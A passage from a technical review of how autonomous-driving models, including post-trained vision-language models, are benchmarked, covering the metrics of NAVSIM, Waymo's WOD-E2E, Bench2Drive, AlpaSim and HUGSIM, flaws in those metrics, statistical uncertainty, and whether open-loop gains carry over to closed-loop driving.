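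Li and colleagues, who developed Drive-R1, tested whether VLMs take the same shortcut. They fine-tuned InternVL2-4B, a general-purpose VLM, to output trajectories without reasoning, then ran it on 799 scenes with and without the camera images.

| Input at test time | Average distance | Distance at 3 seconds | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and past motion | 0.59 m | 0.97 m | 0.22% |
| Past motion only | 0.56 m | 0.90 m | 0.18% |

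The model planned slightly better without the images. The difference in collisions is less than one scene, but removing the images should have made its plans worse if it had been using them.

Training the VLM on three million driving questions first reduced the distance to 0.45 metres, but Li and colleagues found that the gap between planning with and without images remained narrow. They argue that learning from reasoning traces then made the model rely on the images. This is plausible, but they report no test without images for that model or for the final one after RL. Drive-R1's average distance of 0.31 metres on the full validation set is therefore weak evidence that it uses the images.

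*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) disputes the conclusion that open-loop testing is meaningless. It attributes the problems with such testing to the choice of scenes and metrics, and points out that fast tests help researchers develop new methods. The two newer benchmarks change both the scenes and the metrics.

### Waymo: closeness to paths that people rated

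*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, with rare events such as roadworks, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. Waymo chose the scenes by automatic search followed by human review. In one sample of 6.4 million miles of driving, the search kept 0.1%, and the reviewers kept about 30% of that. A model gets images from eight cameras, four seconds of past motion and a command to go left, right or straight, and plans the next five seconds.

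Labellers find the moment when the car has to make a decision. A trajectory model generates up to 64 paths, a program narrows them to about a dozen varied ones, and labellers choose three to grade. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Labellers can deduct more when several faults occur together. At least one path in every scene scores 6 or more, the level that Xu and colleagues treat as safe and feasible. Taken literally, however, the deductions would give a path with one safety violation 8 points, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress.

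A model's plan gets its score from the rated paths near it. If $s$ is a path's rating, the plan earns

$$s\times 0.1^{\,\max\left\{\max\left(\Delta_{\text{lng}}/\tau_{\text{lng}},\ \Delta_{\text{lat}}/\tau_{\text{lat}}\right)-1,\ 0\right\}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's distances from the path along and across the direction of travel, and the $\tau$ values are the permitted distances. From about 40 km/h upwards, a plan can be 4 metres ahead or behind and 1 metre to either side after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. At low speed, these limits shrink by up to half. The program takes the best result among the three paths and averages it over the two times.

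These tolerances are wide compared with the gaps that matter at our roadworks. If the best path is rated 10 and clears the barricades by 30 centimetres, a plan half a metre further left hits them and can still score 10. Outside the permitted area the score drops steeply, and a plan that exceeds the limit by 40% at both times scores about 4, which is also the minimum. Xu and colleagues apply this minimum last, to every plan, so a plan that copies a path rated 2 also scores 4. A simpler version that applies the minimum only outside the permitted area would give the same plan 2.

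Past motion could help here too. Labellers choose a moment when the car has already started to react, for example by braking, and the model receives the car's acceleration. Testing a model without images would show how much it can infer from this motion.

### Do ratings and distance agree?

Xu and colleagues compared distances and ratings across 19 entries in Waymo's competition and found only a mild correlation. WayNet had one of the smallest distances but a much lower rating than most other entries. HMVLM, a VLM trained without RL, had a larger distance than many entries but one of the highest ratings.

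The table shows seven systems with published figures for both. Poutine, NoRD, AutoVLA, Fast-dDrive and HMVLM are VLMs, and DiffusionLTF and UniPlan are diffusion models.

| System | Rater score | Average distance over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 7.99 | 1.21 m |
| Fast-dDrive | 7.82 | 1.25 m |
| HMVLM | 7.74 | 1.33 m |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.72 | 1.36 m |
| NoRD | 7.71 | 1.25 m |
| UniPlan | 7.69 | 1.31 m |
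| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 1.35 m |

The rank correlation is about 0.5, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the systems in the same order. Poutine is best on both. DiffusionLTF has the largest distance but a higher rating than NoRD, which has nearly the smallest distance. Seven systems are too few for a precise estimate. The rater scores are also close together. *NoRD* gives UniPlan's score as 7.69 and *WOD-E2E* gives it as 7.78, enough to move it up three places.

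The disagreement shows that the two measures capture different things, but not which one is better. To validate the rater score, Xu and colleagues checked that it rises with changes that should help. Fine-tuning on rare scenes, adding cameras and sampling several plans raised a baseline's score from 7.14 to 7.39 in three steps. A stronger check would be to have people grade the models' own plans and compare those grades with the formula's scores.

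### NAVSIM: a simulation without feedback

NAVSIM gives the model camera images, optional laser scans, up to 1.5 seconds of history and a direction command. The command comes from the map, so it doesn't reveal the human driver's path. NAVSIM then uses a simulated controller to steer the car along the model's four-second plan among the recorded traffic, and scores the result with the PDMS.

The model plans only once, from a real recorded image, even though the name suggests a simulator. If the planned path drifts towards the barricades after two seconds, the model can't correct it, because the controller follows the original plan to the end. Other drivers don't brake or make room in response to the car. Yang and colleagues therefore classify version 1 as "open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics".

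The benchmark's choice of scenes makes it harder to score well from the car's motion alone. Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which a car that kept its speed and direction would score above 80, which lowered that car's average from 79 to 22. Images clearly matter on the test scenes. The planners with cameras that they tested scored 83 to 84, while a small network that receives only the car's motion and the direction command still scored 65.6 out of 100. TransFuser, one of the planners with cameras, scored 81.8 without speed and acceleration as inputs, about two points less than with them.

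Dauner and colleagues also removed scenes where the human driver scored below 80, mainly to exclude faulty labels. This raised the human average from 91 to about 95. In some of the removed scenes, the human may have driven sensibly and the scoring formula may have been wrong. If so, the human average on the remaining scenes overstates how well the formula fits human driving.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced version 2, which adds a second stage where the model plans again from rendered images that depend on where its first plan led. This tests a limited form of recovery. Version 2's score, the EPDMS, includes extra traffic rules, and researchers also use it without the second stage. FocusDrive's EPDMS of 91.1, for example, comes from version 1's test scenes. The harder navhard split uses the two-stage test.

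### Crowded at the top

Yang and colleagues list the PDMS of 15 post-trained systems built on VLMs or similar large pretrained models. Fourteen of them score between 89.1 and 91.7, and FocusDrive's score of 91.1, from September 2026, is in the same range. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM competition, had already scored 91.3 without a VLM. EvaDrive, a planner without a large pretrained model, has a reported score of 94.9, compared with 94.8 for the human driver.

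On navhard, the two scores that Yang and colleagues list are far apart:

| System | PDMS | EPDMS on the ordinary test scenes | EPDMS on navhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanVLA | 90.3 | 86.4 | 40.1 |
| EponaV2 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 52.0 |

The two systems differ by 0.1 on version 1 but by almost 12 points on the hard split. Version 1 may no longer distinguish them, although two systems are too few to show which differences navhard measures. IRL-VLA's score of 74.9 on navhard scenes is so much higher that it probably leaves out the rendered second stage, so it isn't comparable with theirs.

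NAVSIM gives a deterministic model the same score every time, but retraining the model changes its score. Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser three times with different random seeds and got scores of 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, a standard deviation of 0.56. If other models vary as much, two training runs of the same design will differ by more than half a point about half the time. To tell two designs apart, their average scores would need to differ by roughly 1.6 points with one run of each, or half a point with ten runs of each.

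Three runs give only a rough estimate, models near the top of the scale may vary less, and RL can add variation of its own. Still, the estimate helps in judging the results described earlier. The gains of almost nine points for AutoVLA and NoRD are far too large to be chance. FocusDrive's gain of 2.2 from RL is probably real, its lead of 0.9 over text-only reasoning is uncertain, and FactorDrive's gain of 0.3 from tree search could easily be noise. On 12,146 test scenes, half a point corresponds to about 61 scenes changing from zero to a perfect score, so researchers could also publish which scenes changed.

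### Training on the test score

AutoVLA, NoRD and FocusDrive use PDMS as their main reward on NAVSIM and are then evaluated by PDMS. On Waymo, Poutine and NoRD do the same with the rater score. Imitation training doesn't optimize these scores directly, so when RL beats imitation on such a test, some of the gain may come from fitting the scoring formula rather than from better driving.

Developers can reply that the test scenes are different from the training scenes, so the model can't have memorised the answers. They can also argue that PDMS measures things that matter, since a plan that avoids cyclists and stays on the road is better, and that the purpose of RL is to train for what one wants. Xu and colleagues recommend matching the reward to the test metric. They say that Poutine, trained on ratings, gained more from RL than AutoVLA, trained on distance, but the published gains are 0.08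 points for Poutine and 0.11 for AutoVLA. The half-point gain that Lu and colleagues got by training on ratings supports the recommendation better.

Held-out scenes guard against memorisation, and they revealed overfitting in some of Lu and colleagues' training runs. But they can't reveal a weakness in the scoring formula, because training uses the same formula. A policy that learned to run red lights, which version 1 doesn't penalise, could keep its high score on new scenes.

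A fairer test uses a score that was not the reward. *FocusDrive* comes close, because it trains its model with PDMS as the reward and also reports EPDMS. The table shows the components that are in EPDMS but not in PDMS.

| Component outside the reward | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Driving direction | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Traffic lights | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Lane keeping | 97.8 | 97.1 |
| Comfort compared with recent motion | 98.3 | 98.4 |
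| Extended comfort | 87.5 | 87.2 |

These components hardly changed, so the rise in EPDMS came from the components that the reward already covered. At least for this model, this is evidence against the concern that RL on PDMS harms aspects of driving that the formula leaves out. It also doesn't show that the policy learned to drive well in general.

Across the eleven post-trained systems with both scores in Yang and colleagues' table, however, a higher PDMS tends to go with a lower EPDMS, with a rank correlation of about −0.6. EvaDrive has by far the highest PDMS, but its EPDMS of 86.3 is near the bottom of the group. This pattern suggests overfitting to PDMS but doesn't prove it, because developers may have trained some of the systems for EPDMS instead, or used different versions of the scoring code.

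### Does the score match human preference?

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for situations where EPDMS and people disagree, starting with the human drivers' own scores. Humans average only 90 on EPDMS in NAVSIM's test scenes, mainly because they score 87 for both progress and lane keeping. A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, which can easily happen when a driver moves over to pass barricades safely.

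The researchers paired each human path with an alternative. In some pairs, progress conflicted with lane keeping, and in others the paths differed only in progress. One of the researchers chose the better path in 1,166 test pairs. EPDMS scored the same path higher in 41.4% of them, below the 50% expected by chance.

Song and colleagues deliberately chose pairs where they expected EPDMS to fail, so their results don't show that it is wrong most of the time. In the 503 pairs that differed only in progress, the human path was always the slower one, so EPDMS necessarily scored the alternative higher. The annotator preferred the human path in 304 of these pairs, which means the formula agreed with the annotator in about 40% of them. PDMS also rewards progress and has the same problem. These pairs are good evidence that covering more ground is often not better driving, even when every safety score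 is perfect.

The lane-keeping pairs are weaker evidence, because EPDMS usually exempts drivers from rules that the human driver also broke, which would excuse many of the sensible detours. The published human scores can't include this exemption, because human drivers would then never lose points for lane keeping. So FocusDrive's EPDMS of 91.1 doesn't show that it drives better than the humans, who scored 90.

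Song and colleagues then trained a VLM to choose between the two paths, using SFT followed by a variant of GRPO. It agreed with the annotator in 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without special training. However, always choosing the human's path would have matched the annotator in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%. The VLM's input doesn't identify the human's path, but that path was always the correct answer in the lane-keeping pairs used for training, so the model may have learned partly to recognise human driving instead of judging what the situation requires. Its answer also changed in 18% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths.

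A single annotator labelled these pairs, so nobody knows how often two people would agree on them or how high a critic could reasonably score. Having several annotators label a random sample of scenes would show how often EPDMS goes wrong in ordinary driving. Including plans from before and after RL would also show whether people prefer the ones RL produced.

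## How do simulators test driving, and what do they leave out?

Unlike recorded driving, a simulator can test whether the car recovers from its own mistakes. At each step, the model receives camera images and plans a path, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The simulator then calculates where the car and the other road users have moved, and draws the next images from the car's new position.

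### Bench2Drive's short routes

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) runs in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine. It was designed because CARLA's official test used routes of 7 to 10 kilometres, on which every entry scored below 10 out of 100. It has 44 types of scenario with five routes each, in different towns and weather. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one scenario, which tests skills such as merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way or obeying signs. In one scenario, roadworks block the lane and the car has to move into a neighbouring lane of traffic. In a harder version, that traffic is oncoming.

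Other road users react to the car only in simple ways. Background vehicles follow programmed rules, and scripts trigger the main event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle when the car gets close.

The driving score is the average over all $N$ routes of

$$C_i\times\prod_j p_{ij}$$

where $C_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty factor for one infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for anything else and 0.70 for running a red light. Any infraction also makes the route count as a failure in the success rate. The table applies these rules to five invented drives through roadworks.

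| What the car does | Completed | Penalty factors | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a gap and passes safely | 100% | none | 100 | yes |
| Clips a barricade, then finishes | 100% | 0.65 | 65 | no |
| Clips a barricade and runs a red light | 100% | 0.65 × 0.70 | 45.5 | no |
| Hits a pedestrian, then finishes | 100% | 0.50 | 50 | no |
| Stops halfway and never moves again | 50% | none | 50 | no |

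The driving score falls by the same amount whether the car hits a pedestrian or gets stuck halfway, and the success rate does not distinguish among the four failures. Yang and colleagues list such coarse metrics among the main difficulties in evaluating post-trained models.

*Bench2Drive*'s original rules also multiplied the driving score by 0.70 if the car drove too slowly. The benchmark now reports speed separately, as "efficiency", so driving scores from different versions are not comparable. DriveAdapter, an older imitation-trained model, scored 42.91 in the 2024 paper but 64.22 on the public leaderboard.

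### Where post-trained models stand

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) re-ran eight released models on all 220 routes. The table compares three of its results with published scores for post-trained VLAs.

| Model | Training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TakeVLA | Imitation, then SFT and RL on takeovers | 89.72 | 73.73% |
| CLEAR | Imitation, then closed-loop RL | 85.9 | 68.2% |
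| MindDrive | Imitation, then closed-loop RL | 78.04 | 55.09% |
| ReCogDrive | Not stated on the leaderboard | 71.36 | not given |
| VDRive | Not stated on the leaderboard | 66.25 | not given |
| SimLingo, a VLA | Imitation only | 87.68 | 71.23% |
| TFv6, no language model | Imitation only | 94.47 | 85.91% |
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules, exact traffic data | 96.59 | 91.19% |

Post-trained VLAs do not lead this benchmark. PDM-Lite's score is roughly what a driver with perfect knowledge of the surroundings can achieve, and TFv6 comes close to that score using sensors. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the models also learned from different data. Jia and colleagues published two million frames of expert driving so that everyone could train on the same set, but CLEAR's starting model used 3.1 million examples.

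### When the test software steers

Most driving models output a path, so the score also depends on the software that steers the car along it. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the model's path. The designers meant this to reduce wobble on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios the controller does it in more than half of frames. At our barricades, this could cancel a correct swerve or hide a wrong one.

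The researchers switched this off for two older models, UniAD and VAD, on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's stayed at about 52. In the default test, both models had scored only slightly higher than a program that ignored the cameras, held 5 m/s and steered along the route (48.57).

They also found that the software typically gave UniAD a target point 65 metres ahead, compared with about 5 metres in training. Correcting this raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. The two VLAs in their study, SimLingo and ORION, don't use the default controller, so it did not affect their steering.

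Even when a controller follows the model faithfully, the rule for choosing a speed can change the driving score. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested the same trained model with different rules for choosing among the speeds the model judged safe. Taking the median speed gave a driving score of 74.29, and taking the highest gave 69.53. This difference of almost five points is more than twice what RL added to MindDrive's driving score.

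Bench2Drive's comfort score divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts those with gentle motion, so it treats every second a car stands still as comfortable. The code also confused degrees with radians and assumed 10 measurements a second when CARLA records 20, which made most movement look rough. Across the eight models, comfort had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the calculation and scored comfort by distance, which cut the correlation to 0.06. ORION rose from second-lowest to highest, and SimLingo fell from third-highest to lowest. Anyone with detailed logs of an earlier test can recalculate its comfort score without driving the routes again.

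### AlpaSim's rebuilt streets

NVIDIA's AlpaSim uses Gaussian splatting to turn each recording of a real drive into a three-dimensional scene made of many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which can be rendered from new viewpoints. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim places virtual cameras at the car's current position at every step and renders what they would see. A separate ground model and map are used to check whether the car has hit something or left the road, so a blurred image can cause the driving model to make mistakes without affecting the collision check.

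In the tests for *Alpamayo-R1*, a controller repeatedly calculates the steering and acceleration that keep a simulated car close to the model's plan. The AlpaSim score is the average distance driven between events, which are exits from the road and close encounters. Each simulation stops at its first event.

The researchers used 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, at most 25 minutes of driving. Ignoring simulations that stop early, a car averaging 24 km/h would cover 10 kilometres in that time. Ten events would give a score of 1 kilometre per event, and eight would give 1.25. A car that stands still adds neither distance nor events, so the score doesn't directly penalise excessive caution.

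NVIDIA chose the scenarios for their dense interactions between road users. This makes them demanding, so a car that scores one kilometre would not necessarily have an event every kilometre in ordinary traffic. The 20-second duration can inflate a model's score, because a slow drift may not reach the edge of the road in that time.

Other road users repeat their recorded movements, which can make the score too low or too high. If the car brakes earlier than the human did, the vehicle behind doesn't slow down and may hit it. The at-fault version of the score therefore leaves out rear-end encounters. This removes an unfair penalty, but it also means a car isn't penalized for being hit after braking hard for no reason. The score can be too high when the car moves just as the human did, because every gap is open when the car needs it and the car never has to negotiate with another driver.

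The researchers also excluded events that happened after the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the rendered images become unreliable there. Without this rule, a model could crash because of a smeared image that no real camera would produce. But the rule can also exclude serious failures, such as a crash with an oncoming van after the car swerves 5 metres to avoid the barricades.

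### What changed in the 2026 challenge

NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim driving challenge uses different rules. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, describe them from the perspective of an entrant that came third. A drive now scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays at least 4 metres sideways from the route corridor. Otherwise it scores

$$\min(p/0.8,\ 1)$$

where $p$ is the car's progress as a fraction of the human's. A car that covers 40% of the human's distance gets 0.5, and one that never moves gets 0.

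Straying too far from the route, which could previously remove a crash from the results, now counts as a failure in itself. Gao and colleagues ran AutoVLA on 433 scenes, and it scored zero in 299. In 103 of those 299, it neither caused a collision nor left the road, and many of these zeros were presumably for straying too far from the route. AutoVLA had never trained in AlpaSim, so its poor result is partly due to unfamiliar images and cameras. The stricter rule can also fail a car that safely takes a wide detour.

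Under the new rules, other road users still repeat their recorded movements, and the scoring still ignores traffic lights. The controller can also still cause failures. When Gao and colleagues passed their model's plans to it directly, it sometimes turned the wheel in response to impossibly hard braking demands, and the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. They added a layer of rules that adjusts the car's speed before the plan reaches the controller. This stopped the spins and raised the score from 0.785 to 0.908, but much of the gain came from a rule that keeps the car from driving into the vehicle ahead, so the higher score reflects both the model and the added rules.

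### HUGSIM

HUGSIM also rebuilds recorded streets with Gaussian splatting. Its main metric, the HD-Score, combines checks like NAVSIM's with the share of the route completed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that the checks apply to the path the model predicts, even though the simulator tracks the path the car actually drives. So a plan that avoids barricades can pass even if the controller fails to follow it.

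Gao and colleagues' results on 436 HUGSIM scenarios show why a driving score has to include route completion. Of the seven models they compared, the unmodified version of openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance model they started from, had the best collision and time-to-collision scores, largely because it stalled. Its route completion was only 0.217, and its HD-Score of 0.182 was the lowest.

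### Unrealistic images and traffic

CARLA's images look artificial everywhere, while the rebuilt streets in AlpaSim and HUGSIM look realistic near the recorded path and worse away from it. CARLA therefore suits tests in which the car strays far from its path, and AlpaSim and HUGSIM suit tests of whether a model can handle realistic scenes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the gap between CARLA and the real world and suggest using generative models to make its images more realistic.

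*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces AlpaSim's usual renderer with a generative model. It keeps the traffic, physics and starting positions fixed, so any change in the driving comes from the images. This is a good way to measure how sensitive a driving model is to the renderer. But two renderers can share a fault, so similar results with both would not prove that the car would drive the same way with real cameras.

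Replayed traffic becomes less realistic as the car's timing departs from the human driver's. In 31 of the 35 at-fault front collisions where Gao and colleagues could compare the timing, their model was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. At a junction, two seconds can put the car in front of crossing traffic that the human never met. The car should have yielded, but a real driver in the crossing traffic might have braked and turned the crash into a near miss.

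They also made their model stop in exactly the same place, and for exactly as long, as the human had, but this brought no measurable gain. One reason they give is that a car that stops on time but sets off slightly late can be hit by the recorded vehicle behind it. CARLA's programmed drivers can avoid some of these crashes, but because they follow simple rules, they may yield more predictably than people do.

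### Few scenes and wide uncertainty

*Alpamayo-R1* reports a close-encounter rate of 4% ± 3 for a model without reasoning and 3% ± 2 for the full model. In 75 scenarios, that is about three encounters versus two. This difference, which the paper calls a 25% reduction, is too small to support any conclusion about safety.

Bench2Drive's 220 routes are better, but still few. If they were a random sample, a success rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Comparing two models on the same routes removes some of this uncertainty, but not the variation between repeated runs. Jia and colleagues did not report error bars.

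Evaluations of the same model can also differ widely. The success rate that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report for SimLingo is 6.4 points, or about 14 routes, higher than the one the TakeVLA team measured. This gap is larger than the 5.8 points that RL added to MindDrive. One group measured MindDrive both with and without RL, so software differences should matter less there, but ruling out chance would take repeated training and test runs.

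Gao and colleagues handle this better, comparing models scene by scene and training their final model three times. On their 433 AlpaSim scenes, they treat a difference in score as real only if it exceeds 0.020 with three training runs, or 0.034 with one. By a similar standard, the top three models in their HUGSIM comparison are tied, because their scores differ by at most 0.004 and each is uncertain by about 0.03. Gao and colleagues also used the 433 scenes to develop their model, so the challenge's private test is a fairer measure of its driving.

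### A clock that waits

CARLA benchmarks normally run in synchronous mode, which pauses the simulation until the model responds, whereas a real car would keep moving. AutoVLA takes about four seconds to respond. At 36 km/h, a car would travel almost 40 metres in that time, more than a quarter of a Bench2Drive route.

AlpaSim also seems to wait for the model to finish computing. *FlashDrive* (2026) tested a faster version of a driving VLA on 100 AlpaSim clips and cut the computing time per step from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds. Both versions made the same progress relative to the human driver, which would be surprising if the slower one had been driving on outdated plans. The times include rendering, which a real car doesn't need, so they overstate the delay on the road.

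Pausing the simulation while the model reasons makes sense when researchers want to compare the quality of plans regardless of hardware. But it hides the delay caused by long reasoning, and a correct decision to brake for the road worker is useless if it comes two seconds late. A simulator could account for this delay by keeping the car on its old plan until the new one is ready.

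## Do gains on one test carry over to another, and to a real car?

Few post-trained models have published scores on both NAVSIM, where a model plans once from a recorded scene, and Bench2Drive, where it drives a route in the CARLA simulator. Yang and colleagues list three:

| System | PDMS on NAVSIM | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 64.96 | 40.45% |
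| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.02 | 30.62% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.84 | 57.73% |

AutoVLA, the only one of these systems with a language model, comes last on NAVSIM and first on Bench2Drive. EvaDrive slightly exceeds the human driver's score on NAVSIM but fails on three in five Bench2Drive routes.

So a high PDMS doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving. But the table can't show that training for NAVSIM made EvaDrive worse in CARLA, because the images, training data and controllers also differ. AutoVLA's results even come from different weights, since the 89.1 is from the model after RL and the version that drove in CARLA had only been through SFT. A low Bench2Drive score doesn't prove that a model would drive badly on real roads either. *LaWanle* (2026) leaves CARLA out of its comparison because policies can overfit to the simulator's artificial images and small set of scripted scenes.

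According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, safety-aware scores like PDMS seem to predict closed-loop driving better than distance from the human driver's path does, though models still rank differently in the two kinds of test. Finding out why requires running the same model weights in both.

### Why good plans can add up to bad driving

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, tested planners trained on NAVSIM, none of them VLMs, in closed-loop simulation. They identify two causes of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance. The first is that the simulator's images differ from those in training, which they could largely correct by adapting the planner's image features. The second, which is harder to fix, is that plans are scored as a whole during training, while a car drives only the first part of each plan before making a new one. Training therefore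 doesn't account for how errors build up from plan to plan or how other drivers react. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores dropped sharply once the simulation lasted longer than a single plan.

One of the planners Zhao and colleagues tested, DiffusionDriveV2, adds RL to an earlier model, DiffusionDrive. In reactive traffic, it scored 31.9 and completed 46% of the route, while DiffusionDrive scored 45.3 and completed 60%. The two versions may differ in more than RL, so the comparison doesn't isolate RL's effect. Zhao and colleagues then adapted DiffusionDriveV2 while it drove, mainly by re-scoring its candidate plans and keeping the current plan unless a new one was better. Its score rose to 54.0, which suggests that it had been producing better plans than the ones it chose.

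In open-loop tests, a human driver's recorded motion gives the model hints. These also disappear in closed loop, where the motion comes from the model's own driving. *Driving on Memory* (2026) found that planners without camera images fell substantially further behind a planner with cameras in closed loop than in open loop. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds that a plan can score well even if its intermediate points are hard for a controller to follow. Smoothing those points while keeping the endpoint fixed was enough to win a HUGSIM driving challenge.

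### When RL raises the score and causes more collisions

The most direct evidence about RL comes from *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Toyota and a partner university. They fine-tuned a released diffusion-based planner on 13 kilometres of city driving, then compared several kinds of RL. The open-loop score in the table is an extended version of NAVSIM's. The closed-loop test used 90 four-second events, for which a world model generated the camera video. The released planner had failed half of these in open loop.

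| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Imitation, then RL on single plans | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, then RL on repeated planning | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

RL on single plans, the approach AutoVLA and FocusDrive use, produced the best open-loop score and the worst driving. To find out why, the researchers held the camera images fixed and varied the car's speed. After this training, the first part of each plan was on average 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed. Such a bias barely affects the score. Making the start of the human's trajectory 1 m/s faster changed its score by less than 0.001.

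In closed loop, however, the planner replans about every half second, each time starting from the speed the last plan produced. If nothing in the images made it slow down, seven plans would add almost 5 m/s, or 18 km/h, within four seconds.

To fix this, the researchers keep the recorded images but update the car's speed and position to match the planner's own driving. The reward scores the path that results from several successive plans and also favours starting speeds within the human range. Most of the improvement comes from scoring the driven path, which raised success to 94.4% even without the preference for human speeds. A rollout takes 0.9 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when a world model generates new video, and training with generated video did no better (93.0% success).

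The harm from RL on single plans is less certain than the benefit of the remedy. The drop from 84.4% to 78.1% is about six events, although the RL figures are averages over three training runs. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM scenes, RL on single plans raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%. Gains from open-loop RL can therefore carry over to closed-loop tests, but the open-loop score alone doesn't show whether they have.

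Open-loop quality also gives mixed closed-loop results when it is used to choose between plans rather than as an RL reward. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) used a scorer trained only on open-loop plan quality to choose among Alpamayo-1.5's plans. In AlpaSim, the car made more progress and left the road less often, but collided slightly more often.

### A pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

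In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (November 2026) evaluated the same models in open-loop tests, then in simulation, and then on a test track. They rebuilt 140 nuScenes scenes with Gaussian splatting and added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who walks out from behind it. Each scene has a control that is identical except that no pedestrian appears, so a model that brakes in both hasn't reacted to the pedestrian.

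A rule-based expert shows the correct behaviour. It slows to 4 m/s before it reaches the parked vehicle, whether or not anyone is behind it. If a pedestrian appears, it brakes after a reaction time of half a second. With $d$ for the seconds until the car would reach the pedestrian's path, the car has $4d$ metres left. It uses up 2 metres during the reaction time and should stop 1 metre short, so it has to brake at

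$$a=\frac{4^2}{2\,(4d-3)}=\frac{8}{4d-3}\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The tests range from $d=2$, which needs gentle braking of 1.6 m/s², to $d=1.1$, which needs a hard 5.7 m/s².

Both of the study's training stages use expert supervision instead of RL. In the open-loop stage, the model imitates the expert's trajectories in rebuilt scenes. In the closed-loop stage, the model drives in the simulator and learns from the expert's correct plan for each situation it gets into, without any reward. The study therefore tests whether gains from post-training in general carry over. Training starts from AutoVLA's official weights, but the paper doesn't state whether these come from before or after AutoVLA's RL stage.

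The open-loop stage has five rounds. After each round, the researchers generate more training scenes at the difficulty levels where the model still fails most. With this method, ReCogDrive, another VLA, avoided the pedestrian in 75.1% of its plans, compared with 69.1% after the same amount of training with the new scenes spread evenly. The researchers also mix in ordinary driving data. Without it, ReCogDrive avoided the pedestrian slightly more often, but its error on ordinary driving rose by 41%.

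The table shows open-loop results before and after the five rounds on 200 pairs of unseen scenes. LAW is a planner without a language model.

| Measure | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive | LAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that avoid the pedestrian | 0.261 → 0.579 | 0.390 → 0.765 | 0.967 → 0.791 |
| Slows before the parked vehicle | 0.100 → 0.575 | 0.297 → 0.631 | 1.000 → 0.872 |
| Brakes more once the pedestrian appears | 0.090 → 0.115 | 0.045 → 0.185 | 0.035 → 0.550 |
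| Brakes needlessly in the control | 0.000 → 0.013 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 1.000 → 0.006 |
| Progress in the control, relative to the expert | 0.751 → 0.914 | 0.884 → 0.733 | 0.113 → 0.872 |

The two VLAs learned to slow down near parked vehicles, which is good defensive driving, but they barely learned to brake for the pedestrian. The share of safe plans alone would not have shown this.

The researchers also trained the VLAs to stop before the line at stop signs. AutoVLA's success rate rose from 0.100 to 0.897, and ReCogDrive's rose from 0 to 0.667. These figures are less reliable because the test covers only ten approaches at two intersections.

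### Safer plans, more collisions

In the closed-loop test, each model drives the first half second of its plan, receives new images and plans again. The table gives results on 163 pairs of scenes for the original model, the model after the open-loop stage and the model after the closed-loop stage. A safe passage means the car gets past the pedestrian's path without hitting anything or leaving its route.

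| Model | Pedestrian collisions | Safe passages | Progress in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.356 → 0.749 → 0.123 | 0.595 → 0.227 → 0.785 | 0.948 → 0.978 → 0.915 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.436 → 0.098 → 0.049 | 0.153 → 0.429 → 0.859 | 0.747 → 0.788 → 0.954 |
| LAW | 0.000 → 0.000 → 0.018 | 0.000 → 0.227 → 0.423 | 0.041 → 0.985 → 0.962 |

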